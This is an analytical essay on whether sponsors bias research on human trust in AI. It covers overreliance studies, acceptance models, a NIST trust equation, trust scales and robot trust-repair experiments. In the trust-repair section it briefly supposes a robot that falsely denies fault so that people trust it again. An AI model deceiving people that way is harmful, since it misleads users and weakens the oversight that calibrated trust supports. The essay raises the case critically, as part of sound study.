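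Some of the best-known work on overreliance has involved company researchers, which suggests that companies don't want only good news about trust. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, tested whether people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, although many researchers had hoped they would help people spot mistakes.

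In the invented example of 100 decisions, suppose an explanation makes the user 10 percentage points more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. When the AI is right 80 times, the user accepts 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, and so makes 6 more correct decisions. When the AI is right 60 times, the gain falls to 2, and when it is right 50 times, there is no gain. As with the persuasive design, the user agrees more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad. A company that tested its explanations only on an accurate system, and counted only correct decisions, would conclude that they worked.

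In 2022, Microsoft researchers also published a review of research on overreliance, focusing on why people accept wrong answers from AI. A company that only wanted people to trust its AI products would be unlikely to choose this subject. The review is a better counterexample than a general statement about responsible AI because critics and competitors can use it.

Company employees have also published findings that could reduce trust in particular products. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, who was then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-recognition systems had racial and gender biases. The Brookings article cites their work as an example of the outside checking that companies need. Members of an MIT project wrote the article. Although the project has grants from Microsoft, IBM and the consultancy Accenture, as well as from public and charitable sources, they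 warned that companies have too much influence over AI research.

Tolerance for such work may vary between companies and over time. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Google later fired Gebru for refusing to retract a paper about problems with large language models. Readers of published work can't see what a company decided not to publish. Research on overreliance can also benefit a company by making it look responsible to regulators and customers.

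These doubts, however, apply to almost any company research. If a paper on raising trust counts as evidence of company influence, and a paper warning about overtrust counts as public relations, no paper could count against the theory. The Microsoft work should count as evidence that a large AI company has paid people to study overreliance, but it doesn't show how much of this research companies support compared with research on adoption.

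### When a company gains from calibrated trust

A company has good commercial reasons to want calibrated trust. Customers who rely on a product in the wrong situation may be harmed, and may sue or stop using it. Knowles and colleagues cite one study in which people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. In another, people who lost trust in an algorithm also lost trust in the organisation behind it. A company that oversells one product may therefore find it harder to sell the next.

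Other parts of the business have the opposite incentive. A salesperson is paid when a customer signs, which usually happens before anyone has found the product's weaknesses. A service funded by advertising or per-use fees earns more when people use it more often, even if they should have checked some of its answers elsewhere.

The 100 decisions allow a rough estimate of when the calibrating design is more profitable. Suppose the company earns 1 unit for each answer the user accepts, and loses c units in refunds, lawsuits and lost customers for each accepted answer that is wrong. With the persuasive design, the user accepts 95 answers, 19 of them wrong, so the company makes 95 − 19c units. With the calibrating design, the user accepts 78 answers, 6 of them wrong, so the company makes 78 − 6c units. The calibrating design is more profitable only if c is above 17/13, or about 1.3.

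The relevant loss here is the company's, which may be much smaller than the user's. Suppose each accepted error does 10 units of harm.

| Share of the harm the company pays for | Cost to the company per error | Profit with persuasive design | Profit with calibrating design |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1 | 76 | 72 |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 47.5 | 63 |
| Half | 5 | 0 | 48 |

In this invented example, a company that pays for only a tenth of the harm does slightly better by persuading people to trust its product than by calibrating their trust, although users suffer 190 units of harm instead of 60. If it pays for a quarter, calibration is clearly better for the company too. The same company, with the same goals, may therefore reasonably fund calibration research for a medical product and trust-raising research for a free app.

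By this reasoning, carmakers should be among the strongest supporters of calibration, because crashes are expensive and easy to trace to a manufacturer. GM's study seems to contradict this, but the timing may explain it. Carmakers were still developing these vehicles when GM gave the grant, so customers could not yet crash them, and the pressing question was whether anyone would want to ride in them. A manufacturer with thousands of such cars on the road would have much more reason to study when drivers stop paying attention.

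In GM's study, the researchers also asked participants after the crash how responsible the car, its designers and the company that made it were, and whether they should be punished. Participants blamed them 0.44 standard deviations less when the car had a name, Iris, and a voice than when it had neither. The other driver had caused the accident, so blaming the car less was reasonable. The researchers did not test a crash that was the car's own fault. If a friendly voice reduced blame there too, it would both increase people's trust in the car and partly protect the manufacturer when that trust turned out to be misplaced.

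## Public funding and the goal of adoption

Many governments want people to use more AI, usually because they expect it to bring economic growth or better public services. Officials often name low trust as one of the obstacles. When they began to do so, researchers had already spent years treating trust as a predictor of whether people will use a technology, and they had a cheap method that was easy to apply to AI.

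### How trust became a predictor of use

In the 1980s, employers often bought office software that their staff then ignored. Fred Davis, a doctoral student at MIT, proposed the Technology Acceptance Model in 1985 to explain why. In its later and better-known form, the model has four steps:

1. A person forms a belief about how much effort a system would take to use (perceived ease of use).
2. The person also forms a belief about whether the system would improve their work (perceived usefulness). An easier system tends to seem more useful, because it leaves more time for the job itself.
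3. Both beliefs affect whether the person intends to use the system. In Davis's 1985 version, the beliefs shaped an attitude that led straight to use. Davis and two colleagues added intention in 1989, after attitude, and later versions mostly dropped the attitude.
4. The intention leads to use, unless something prevents it.

In a study Davis published in 1989, 112 people at an IBM laboratory in Toronto rated two programs available to them. How much they said they used the programs correlated with perceived usefulness at 0.63 and with perceived ease of use at 0.45. Once Davis controlled for usefulness, ease of use had little further relation to reported use.

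Davis and Venkatesh wrote in 1996 that the model came out of a contract with IBM Canada, which used it to estimate the market for new products. Researchers without such a contract later used it too, probably because it is short, needs only a questionnaire and predicts fairly well.

Researchers added trust to the technology acceptance model when they applied it to online shopping. Online shoppers send money to sellers they don't know, a risk that office workers seldom face when they use a word processor. In 2003, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub surveyed experienced online shoppers and found that trust in the shop predicted their intention to buy, as did usefulness and ease of use.

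Choi and Ji (2015), two engineers at Yonsei University in Seoul, applied the same idea to self-driving cars. They asked 552 drivers what they thought of such cars and whether they intended to use one. They expected three beliefs to produce trust: that the driver can understand what the car is doing (system transparency), that the car performs well (technical competence), and that the driver can take back control at will (situation management).

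| Path tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Transparency, competence and situation management → trust | All three raised trust |
| Trust → perceived risk | More trust, less perceived risk |
| Trust → intention to use | A major predictor |
| Perceived usefulness → intention to use | A major predictor |
| Sense of who or what controls events → intention to use | Significant |
| Taste for thrills → intention to use | Not significant |

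Choi and Ji estimated these paths with partial least squares, a method that combines each person's answers on a topic into one score and then calculates how strongly the scores predict each other. Each path has a coefficient in standard deviations. With a hypothetical coefficient of 0.4 from trust to intention, a driver whose trust was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have an intention 0.4 standard deviations above average, if the other scores were equal. Coefficients multiply along a chain, so if the one from competence to trust were 0.3, a one standard deviation increase in belief in the car's competence would raise intention by 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, standard deviations through trust.

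All these answers came from one survey, so the direction of each arrow comes from the theory rather than the data. Someone excited about self-driving cars may rate them as competent, trustworthy and useful without any of these beliefs causing the others.

### What the model leaves out

The model does not include the car's actual performance, only the driver's opinion of it, which it calls "technical competence." If one car needs a human to take over every 10,000 kilometres and another every 100, drivers who have read the same brochure for both will give the same answers, and the model will predict the same intention to use them. Not watching the road might be reasonable in the first car after some experience, but it would be very dangerous in the second. Drivers could not buy a finished self-driving car in 2015, so the survey could measure only their intention to use one, not how a real failure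 would affect their trust.

Surveys of people who own the technology can come closer to showing whether trust is justified. In *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tesla drivers reported high trust in two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Summon. Drivers who had seen their car do something unexpected trusted Autopilot less, which was appropriate if the surprise revealed a real weakness. But trust in both systems also rose over time, regardless of what drivers had experienced. They may have learned where the systems worked, or become complacent. Under an acceptance model, either would count as progress, because trust rose and was correlated with more frequent use.

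This is not a flaw in a model that companies use to forecast demand. *Examination of trust and sustainability concerns in autonomous vehicle adoption* openly aims to help companies develop "their penetration strategies". It becomes a problem when a reader treats a positive coefficient as a recommendation. Choi and Ji's results suggest that a carmaker could gain users by building a more competent car or by making the same car seem more competent, and the survey cannot distinguish between the two.

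The Yonsei group also had governments in mind. Earlier the same year, in *Driver's Trust and Requirements Study for Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, Choe, Kim and colleagues (2015) had looked for factors that affect drivers' trust. A transport ministry needs to know whether people will use autonomous cars, but it also has to decide how far people should rely on them, which requires data on the cars.

### Trustworthy systems or more trust

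Officials who write about trust in AI may want better systems or more confident users, and they often want both. If a system improves but people's opinion of it stays the same, an official who wanted trustworthy AI has made progress, while one who wanted more trust has not and may start to look for other ways to change people's minds.

In its February 2020 White Paper on AI, the European Commission argued for trust as a means to adoption, calling lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". But its main remedy was a set of legal requirements for high-risk systems, covering training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight (later a duty under the EU AI Act). A company could not meet these just by making a system seem more trustworthy. The Commission also directed some of its research funding toward making systems more reliable and transparent. In a 2021 call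 under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, it asked for "verifiable robustness" and transparency, though the call's title also included the goal of boosting industrial competitiveness.

European policy rests on the assumption that people will trust AI systems if engineers make them trustworthy. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. People often judge a system by limited or irrelevant cues, so they may not trust even a safe one. Studies have had mixed results on whether making AI easier to interpret increases trust. An agency that judges its policy by uptake could therefore require trustworthy systems, see little change in use, and conclude that it should try to change how people perceive them instead.

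Britain's main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, put both aims into the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which it launched in 2020 with £33 million. It wanted systems that were "trustworthy in principle" and "trusted in practice". It funded a central hub and six research groups. Five of the groups worked on verification, security, resilience, functionality, and governance and regulation. Only the sixth, led from Heriot-Watt University, focused on trust itself. It studied how to establish, maintain and repair trust, the same three verbs that the US Air Force uses in its calls. Most of the programme's themes were therefore about making systems deserve trust, although a researcher in the trust group could have studied only how to increase it.

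The same funder paid for the review by Everett and colleagues, who ask whether people should trust machines. They observe that computer scientists are trying to make AI trusted "to ensure adoption and drive uptake". Public money has therefore supported critics of the adoption goal as well as people who share it.

The US Department of Homeland Security funded an Arizona State University project on a scorecard for AI systems. According to ASU News' *Trust, but verify* (2023), the scorecard has nine criteria adapted from standards for judging intelligence reports written by people, and the researchers were testing whether it measures trustworthiness. The wider purpose was to help government and industry buy AI that people would feel confident using. This is also an adoption goal, but a valid scorecard would give buyers grounds to reject a bad system even if their staff liked it.

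### An equation for user trust

The clearest move from building better systems to studying users' perceptions came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST has described its broader work in testimony to Congress as improving "the trustworthiness of AI". But Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that NIST published for comment, argued that meeting technical requirements "won't ensure widespread adoption of AI", because users decide whom and what to trust. They proposed an equation:

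user's trust = user's general readiness to trust AI × usability × perceived technical trustworthiness

The last term covers nine characteristics, including accuracy, safety, privacy and accountability. The user rates how much each one matters, and these ratings become weights that add up to 1. Each characteristic has a measured value, which the formula divides by the task's risk, rated from 1 to 10. Stanton and Jensen gave figures for a doctor using a diagnostic system in critical care and for a student using an app that picks music. Applying their formula to all nine characteristics gives the last two rows below.

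| | Doctor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the task | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Safety | 85% | 5% |
| Accountability | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average of all nine | 74% | 58% |
| Perceived technical trustworthiness (average ÷ risk) | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The doctor needs more evidence than the student before trusting a system, which is sensible and close to the idea of calibration. But the doctor's system scores zero for accountability, one of the three characteristics the doctor considers most important, and still averages 74 per cent because high scores offset low ones in the formula. Making the system fully accountable would raise the doctor's trust by about a fifth, while doubling its usability score would double that trust. Part of the increase from usability might be warranted, because usability includes how well people perform with the system, but it also includes how much they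 enjoy using it.

Stanton and Jensen presented the equation as an illustration, and it has no term for how much trust the user ought to have. They knew the danger of trusting too much, and described experiments in which people had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Most guessed "add two" and tested only sequences that fitted, so they missed the real rule, which was that the numbers must increase. People whom the experimenters had made distrustful were more likely to test sequences that could prove their guess wrong. A person checking an AI's answers needs the same habit. Yet the draft ends with the hope that research on trust will "enable use and acceptance of this promising technology".

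In *Standard Evasions*, published in *Real Life*, Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, objected that NIST had set out to measure trust without asking whether the systems deserved it. Keyes also argued that using a system is poor evidence of trusting it, because employers and governments often leave people no choice. In earlier interviews, Keyes and two colleagues had found that transgender users of Siri and Alexa expected the assistants to work but distrusted what Apple and Amazon wanted from them. An equation about one user, one system and one task does not account for distrust of a company's aims.

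The first charge is a little unfair to NIST, which had separate projects on trustworthiness that the draft was meant to complement. The second is harder to answer. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2022), a comment from a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, made a related point about the doctor. The patient has the most to lose from a wrong diagnosis but isn't the user. A system loyal to the hospital might keep costs down, and one loyal to the doctor might reduce the risk of being sued. The institute wanted NIST to add loyalty to its list of characteristics, partly because this would increase trust, so even this critic used the adoption argument.

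NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023 without giving a reason, but the research continued. NIST's *Human-Centered SI* page, updated in October 2026, describes an online study in which federal employees and members of the public imagined using AI and reported how much they would trust it. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order substituted for AI.) The study tested existing trust questionnaires, and their scores mostly related to other variables as theory predicted. Because the systems were imaginary, the study could not show whether people trusted them too much. But the results helped NIST write questions for a programme that tests real applications, both in regular use and with people who try to break them. Comparing the answers to those questions with the test results could show whether people's trust matches how well each application works.

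### Adoption in US policy since 2025

American officials have put adoption first more openly since 2025. In April of that year Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, sent federal agencies a memo, M-25-21, about their own use of AI. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), said agencies were now "empowered to drive AI innovation". Agencies must still manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. The memo tells them to stop such uses if they can't meet its minimum requirements.

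In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, a federal technology official, said that the new policies would save money while "increasing public trust through the Federal use of AI". This reverses the order in the Technology Acceptance Model, where trust leads to use. Use could increase trust for good reasons if agencies' systems work well and the public can see the results. But as the Tesla survey suggests, trust may also grow simply because people get used to a technology.

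Three months later, the White House's national strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), listed "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" among the causes of slow adoption, as the National Law Review reports, along with complicated regulation and unclear standards for managing risk. It proposed a "try-first" culture in American industry. Trying a tool on a small scale is a good way to find out whether it deserves trust, if somebody records its errors and is free to stop using it. The plan also called for research to make AI systems more robust and to understand how they work, which would improve the systems themselves.

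More recent orders have kept adoption as a goal. In December 2025, the White House took credit in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* for changes meant to "encourage adoption of AI applications across sectors". In June 2026, its *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* referred to "accelerating responsible AI adoption". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the expectation of "trustworthy AI adoption" to two orders from the first Trump administration. Those orders also asked for risk-based principles and lists of the AI that agencies used.

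None of these documents is a call for research proposals on trust, and they are weak evidence that funding changed the questions researchers asked. A researcher can quote them to justify studying either how to increase trust or why staff distrust a particular tool. Public agencies may also have borrowed the adoption argument from researchers, since trust had been part of acceptance models for 17 years when the European Commission published its White Paper.

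### What people lose by trusting too little

A good argument for the adoption goal is that people often reject tools that would help them. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published experiments in which people earned money for accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students would perform. They chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate, but people who had watched it make forecasts, and make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues called this effect algorithm aversion.

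Unlike an acceptance survey, these experiments could show that rejecting the model was a mistake that cost people money, because the researchers knew how accurate both forecasters were. In a later study, the same three researchers tested a remedy. Where a sponsor might have tried a reassuring message, they let people adjust the model's forecasts slightly. More people chose to use the model, and their forecasts improved.

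It remains unclear how common undertrust is. Everett and colleagues report that trust falls quickly when an algorithm makes an error, particularly on a task that seems easy. But in 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. A public agency therefore has to check whether citizens trust AI too little, for each system and each group of users, rather than assume that they do.

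*A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era*, by Krueger, Riedl and colleagues, argues that trust in AI encourages people to adopt it, and that a lack of trust can harm society through inefficiency, financial losses, less innovation and greater inequality. The 15 researchers include Gefen, who helped bring trust into the acceptance model, and Peter Hancock, who led the Army-linked meta-analysis of trust in robots. They want to "bolster trust in AI" and to have developers, investors, regulators and users help plan the research.

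They worry that AI erodes trust when it discriminates against job applicants, collects personal data without consent or produces convincing fake videos. But people who trust such systems less after learning about these harms are responding sensibly, so these examples make the goal of adoption less convincing. If investors and developers help choose the research questions, researchers may also find it harder to conclude that people should use a product less.

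### O'Neill's alternative

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since the early 2000s that societies should stop treating more trust as a goal. In a 2013 talk, O'Neill said the aim should be "more trust in the trustworthy but not in the untrustworthy", since trusting a fraudster is worse than withholding trust. O'Neill also doubts that polls about trust in general mean much, because people trust others for particular things. One might trust a primary-school teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. To place trust well, people need evidence of whether someone is competent, honest and reliable at the task.

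An invented example shows how far the two aims can diverge. An agency buys ten AI tools, and its staff use none of them. Staff have 100 decisions to make for each tool. Six of the tools would each add 10 correct decisions, and the other four would each cause 10 more mistakes. A campaign that persuades staff to use all ten gains 60 correct decisions and loses 40, a net gain of 20. If staff can instead find out which tools work and use only those, they gain all 60. Yet the campaign achieves 100 per cent adoption, while selective use achieves only 60 per cent. If only four of the ten tools were good, the campaign would cause a net loss of 20 correct decisions, while selective use would still gain 40.

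O'Neill's aim is compatible with raising trust in a tool that people wrongly reject, like the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. The practical objection is that most people can't test an AI system themselves, and a busy nurse or benefits officer has no time to read a technical report. They depend on regulators, employers or independent testers to check the system, so they need to judge whether those bodies are competent and honest. They have less reason to believe a public agency's assurances about a system if the agency also promotes it.

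## How measures and experimental designs favour higher trust

Trust researchers usually decide how often the AI system in an experiment will be right, so they can measure whether people trust it as much as its accuracy warrants. Many use designs that cannot show this, though they might have chosen those designs even without a sponsor.

### A typical experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI adviser should have a friendly voice. Half of the participants use the adviser with the voice and half without it, and the advice is equally accurate in both groups. Everyone then rates their trust on a seven-point scale. If the average is higher with the voice, the researcher reports that the voice improved trust.

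Benk and colleagues describe experiments on AI explanations in which participants spend a single session checking answers the experimenters prepared in advance, with no explicit risk if they trust a bad one. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that most researchers measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. The questions vary a good deal. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues reviewed 34 papers, 19 of them experiments, in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025). In nine of the experiments, the researchers wrote their own questions, such as "How trustworthy did the robot appear to you?"

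Because the adviser's accuracy never changes, the researcher can't tell whether trust would change with it. In the invented results below, the researcher adds a second feature, which shows users where the AI tends to fail, and also tests both features on a worse AI.

| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 4.5 | 4.0 |
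| Friendly voice | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Shows where the AI tends to fail | 5.5 | 3.0 |

A researcher who tested only the better AI would see the same one-point gain from both features. With the worse AI, the voice still adds a point, but showing the failures subtracts one.

Recording what people do helps only if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose each group has 50 people who each get 40 pieces of advice from an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time. Each group then gets 1,900 pieces of right advice but only 100 pieces of wrong advice. If people accept about half of the wrong advice, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 3 points for right advice accepted at the same rate. The true margins are wider, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If the voice made people accept 10 percentage points more of the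 wrong advice, the researcher would probably miss it.

Many researchers don't record behaviour. A questionnaire is a poor substitute, because people don't always act on the trust they report. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, cites experiments in which reported trust and behaviour did not correspond.

### The most widely used trust scale

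Researchers who don't write their own questions often use a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues developed at the State University of New York at Buffalo under a US Air Force contract. They presented it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), but later researchers usually cite the version published in a journal in 2000.

The Buffalo team wanted a scale based on data, since earlier questionnaires had relied on each researcher's own theory of trust. They built it in three steps:

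1. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing and judged which words from a long list were related to them. This left 96 words.
2. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. The team kept 30 words that had strong links to one or the other.
3. Thirty people rated how similar these words were to each other, in all 435 possible pairs. Ten of them did so with automated systems in mind. The team grouped the words by similarity and wrote a statement for each of the 12 groups.

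Five of the statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Some differ greatly from the original words. For example, "The system is reliable" represents a group that included "love" and "friendship". The last statement is "I am familiar with the system", so someone who has used a bad system for years could score higher just for knowing it well.

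Nobody used an automated system during this process. The words "overtrust" and "complacency" were among the 96, but neither was among the final 30. A statement about overtrust might not have helped much, because people who trust a system too much rarely know it.

Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and said that, to validate it, researchers should make a system work worse and check that people both rely on it less and rate it lower. This test of calibration appears in a report that the Air Force paid for, so the military contract doesn't explain why so many later researchers used the scale with a system whose quality never changed.

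The scale was validated late. The HRI Scale Database, hosted by George Mason University, rates the scale's development at 46 per cent because it met 6 of 13 guidelines. The database's expert reviewers found no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity. They also noted that participants had rated words and it was unclear whether anyone had tested the finished statements.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) have since done much of the missing work in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In their first study, 270 people read a short description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the good systems, a very large difference. Scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's recommendations. But participants only read about the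 systems, and the descriptions made their quality fairly plain. Quality is harder to notice while using a system, and people who say they would follow its advice may not do so. Still, the scale can register a difference in quality when there is one, so the problem in the typical experiment lies more in its design than in the questionnaire.

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that people's answers on the original scale were skewed towards positive ratings. The scale had appeared unaltered in at least 100 reports, so the skew could affect many findings.

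Whether this skew supports the idea that the field's methods favour trust depends on how researchers use the scores. If the scale adds half a point to everyone's rating, the extra half point cancels out when a researcher compares two designs. If many people already give high ratings, a new feature has less room to raise them, which makes an increase in trust harder to detect. The skew is most misleading when someone reads a score as a level of trust, for example by reporting that staff "trust" a new system because they gave it an average of 5 out of 7.

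### Miller's objection

Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argues that the usual experiments on explanations for AI cannot show that a rise in trust is an improvement. The argument applies just as well to machines' voices, faces and apologies. Trust is warranted only if the machine's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts every machine will be right about the trustworthy ones, but only by luck. Participants also start an experiment with almost no evidence about the machine, so the experimenter cannot know whether their initial trust was too high or too low. If an explanation then raises trust, Miller writes, "this is meaningless if we do not know the trustworthiness". A good explanation should lower trust in a model that is worse than people thought.

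Miller therefore wants experimenters to vary how trustworthy the machine is. Participants should also do a task with a measurable result, know that they can lose something (such as a bonus payment) by trusting badly, and be free to choose whether to rely on the machine. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, a survey of experimental methods, found that researchers had not fully built this vulnerability into their experiments, although most definitions of trust include it.

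"Meaningless" is too strong. An experiment with one fixed level of accuracy can show that a friendly voice affects trust, which a designer who wants to avoid misleading people needs to know, though it can't show that the effect is an improvement. Miller may also ask for more than is necessary. If a single AI is sometimes wrong, researchers can test whether a feature helps people tell its right answers from its wrong ones by recording separately how often people accept each. This matters outside the laboratory because a hospital, for example, would not let a researcher make its diagnostic software worse for an experiment.

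### Trust repair

Definitions of trust repair include the goal of increasing trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022) define repair as an effort to restore trust after an actual or perceived violation. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) describes it as an act meant "to enhance an individual's trust". Robots usually attempt repair with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise.

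Repairing trust is a sensible aim if people overreact to one mistake, or if engineers have since fixed the fault. If the fault is still there, lower trust is the correct response, and successful trust repair undoes it. This is clearest when a robot falsely denies that it was at fault and people trust it again because they believe the denial.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, ran a careful experiment of this kind. Each of 54 people solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles the robot failed on purpose. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or moved its arm without having picked anything up. It then responded in one of three ways:

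- It carried on as if nothing had happened.
- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the person to make any fixes that were needed.
- It said exactly what had gone wrong and apologised. If it had misplaced or failed to pick up a piece, it also corrected the mistake.

Participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed. The average was 6.66 out of 7 after the first puzzle, which had no failures, and fell to 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, both kinds of apology led to higher trust than silence did. Trust after the vague apology, which left the repair to the person, did not differ significantly from trust after the full explanation with a correction, although 54 people may be too few to detect a modest difference.

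The robot failed in every second puzzle whatever it said, so its apologies did not make it more reliable or consistent. Some of the extra trust may still have been warranted, because a robot that notices its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't, and even the vague apology prompted the person to check. Tabatabaei and colleagues would have needed to vary how often the robot failed, or how often it was right when it said it had failed, to find out whether people trusted it the right amount.

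Other repair studies have a similar gap. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants had a human or robot partner that missed a hazard. When the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, ratings of its ability, integrity and goodwill recovered, even though missing the threat had given people a reason to doubt its ability. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test whether a joke helps a warehouse robot regain trust after a minor error, although a joke gives no information about whether the robot will repeat the error. They will ask participants about trust, trust recovery, the experience and whether they would use the robot again.

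Despite this effort, trust repair doesn't work very well. Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each strategy with no repair. Apologies and explanations did best, but the overall effect was small. In Hindi's *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (2025), Esterwood calls the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and says researchers need to change course because the methods "don't work well enough to be useful".

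The small effect is bad news only if the robots had improved, because people were then missing out on a useful machine. If the robots had not improved, it means that people are hard to talk out of a sound judgement, which human oversight needs. An average across 22 studies can't distinguish these cases unless the researchers recorded whether the robot got better.

Esterwood does distinguish between regaining trust and fixing the robot. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), an earlier experiment by the same pair found that trust never fully recovered after three mistakes, each followed by an attempt to repair trust. Esterwood advised that robots should be sure they have mastered a task before trying to regain trust, and worried that a robot that had learned from its mistakes might never get the chance to show it. A researcher could test for this distinction by having half of the robots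 apologise and, independently, fixing the fault in half of them. A good apology would restore trust in the robots that now work and leave people wary of the others.

### A design that can detect calibration

An experimenter who wants to know whether a feature calibrates trust could proceed as follows:

1. Prepare two versions of an AI, one right 90 per cent of the time and one right 70 per cent, without telling participants which they have.
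2. Give half of the people using each version the new feature.
3. In each trial, let the person answer alone, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer.
4. Pay a bonus for correct final answers, so that trusting badly costs something.
5. Count how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

Researchers have already used the third step. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people tried to recognise images over 40 trials. They answered once before and once after receiving advice, then rated their trust. The first answer matters because agreeing with advice is weak evidence of trust if the person had already reached the same answer.

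The simplest summary is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the rate for wrong advice. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, this difference was 25 percentage points at first, 0 with the persuasive design, and 60 with the calibrating design. Comparing the two versions of the AI shows whether people also rely more on the better one overall.

Some experiments use other designs. Miller describes one by Huber and colleagues in which people first watched two agents of different quality, then chose which one to rely on without seeing its answer. In a study by Hussein and colleagues, people could rely on the agent or do the task themselves.

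At Amazon, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, developed a measure to detect when people follow a model too closely. It divides the information that a person's answers share with the model's answers by the information they share with the correct answers:

trust score = information shared with the model's answers ÷ information shared with the correct answers

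A score above 1 means that the person agrees more closely with the model than with the truth, which is a useful warning of overtrust. A score below 1 can come from ideal use of the model, so Miller's description of 1 as perfect calibration and lower scores as too much distrust can't be right in general. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the model is right 80 per cent of the time, with its errors evenly spread, a person who always ends up with the correct answer scores only about 0.28. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice are easier to interpret.

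The full design needs many more participants than the typical experiment, which estimates one difference, between people with and without the feature. The full design also tests whether that difference changes with the AI's accuracy, so the researcher has to compare two differences, each with its own uncertainty. Estimating the change as precisely as the original difference takes four times as many participants, for example 400 instead of 100.

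### Explanations that need no sponsor

Cost alone could explain much of the field's preference for questionnaires. A doctoral student with a small budget may know what Miller recommends and still be unable to afford it. Funding could add to this preference through industrial selection if sponsors want quick results. Studies with large grants could help distinguish the two explanations. If money is the obstacle, well-funded teams should vary reliability and record behaviour more often, whoever pays them. If sponsors' preferences matter, well-funded teams whose sponsor wants the technology adopted should still tend to leave these steps out, while equally well-funded teams with other sponsors include them.

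Many studies are also short because students have to graduate and conferences have deadlines. Short studies can miss overtrust that develops slowly. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Alzahrani and others in which people's trust in a robot rose over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. Participants may have learned to work around the errors or stopped worrying about them, and a one-hour study would have missed either change. A sponsor that wants results within a year would make the problem worse. One could separate the sponsor's influence from that of the academic calendar by checking whether, among projects with equally long grants, those whose sponsors have an interest in adoption still choose shorter experiments.

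Journals may add to the pattern by preferring papers that report an effect. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* found that the variables researchers studied raised trust overall. That could be because studies without an effect went unpublished, or because researchers chose features they expected people to like. But a preference for positive results doesn't explain why higher trust counts as the positive result. If a feature helped people reject more bad advice, that would also be an effect, and a journal could publish it just as easily. Researchers must already have decided that more trust is better, and a sponsor could have influenced that decision.

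A sponsor could also discourage researchers from publishing disappointing results. Small studies need a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if rejection by journals is the only reason such results go unpublished, small published studies should show larger effects than big ones by about the same amount for every kind of funder. A wider gap among studies whose sponsor gains from adoption would suggest that the sponsor matters as well. Comparing registered study plans with published results would give better evidence, as it does in medicine.

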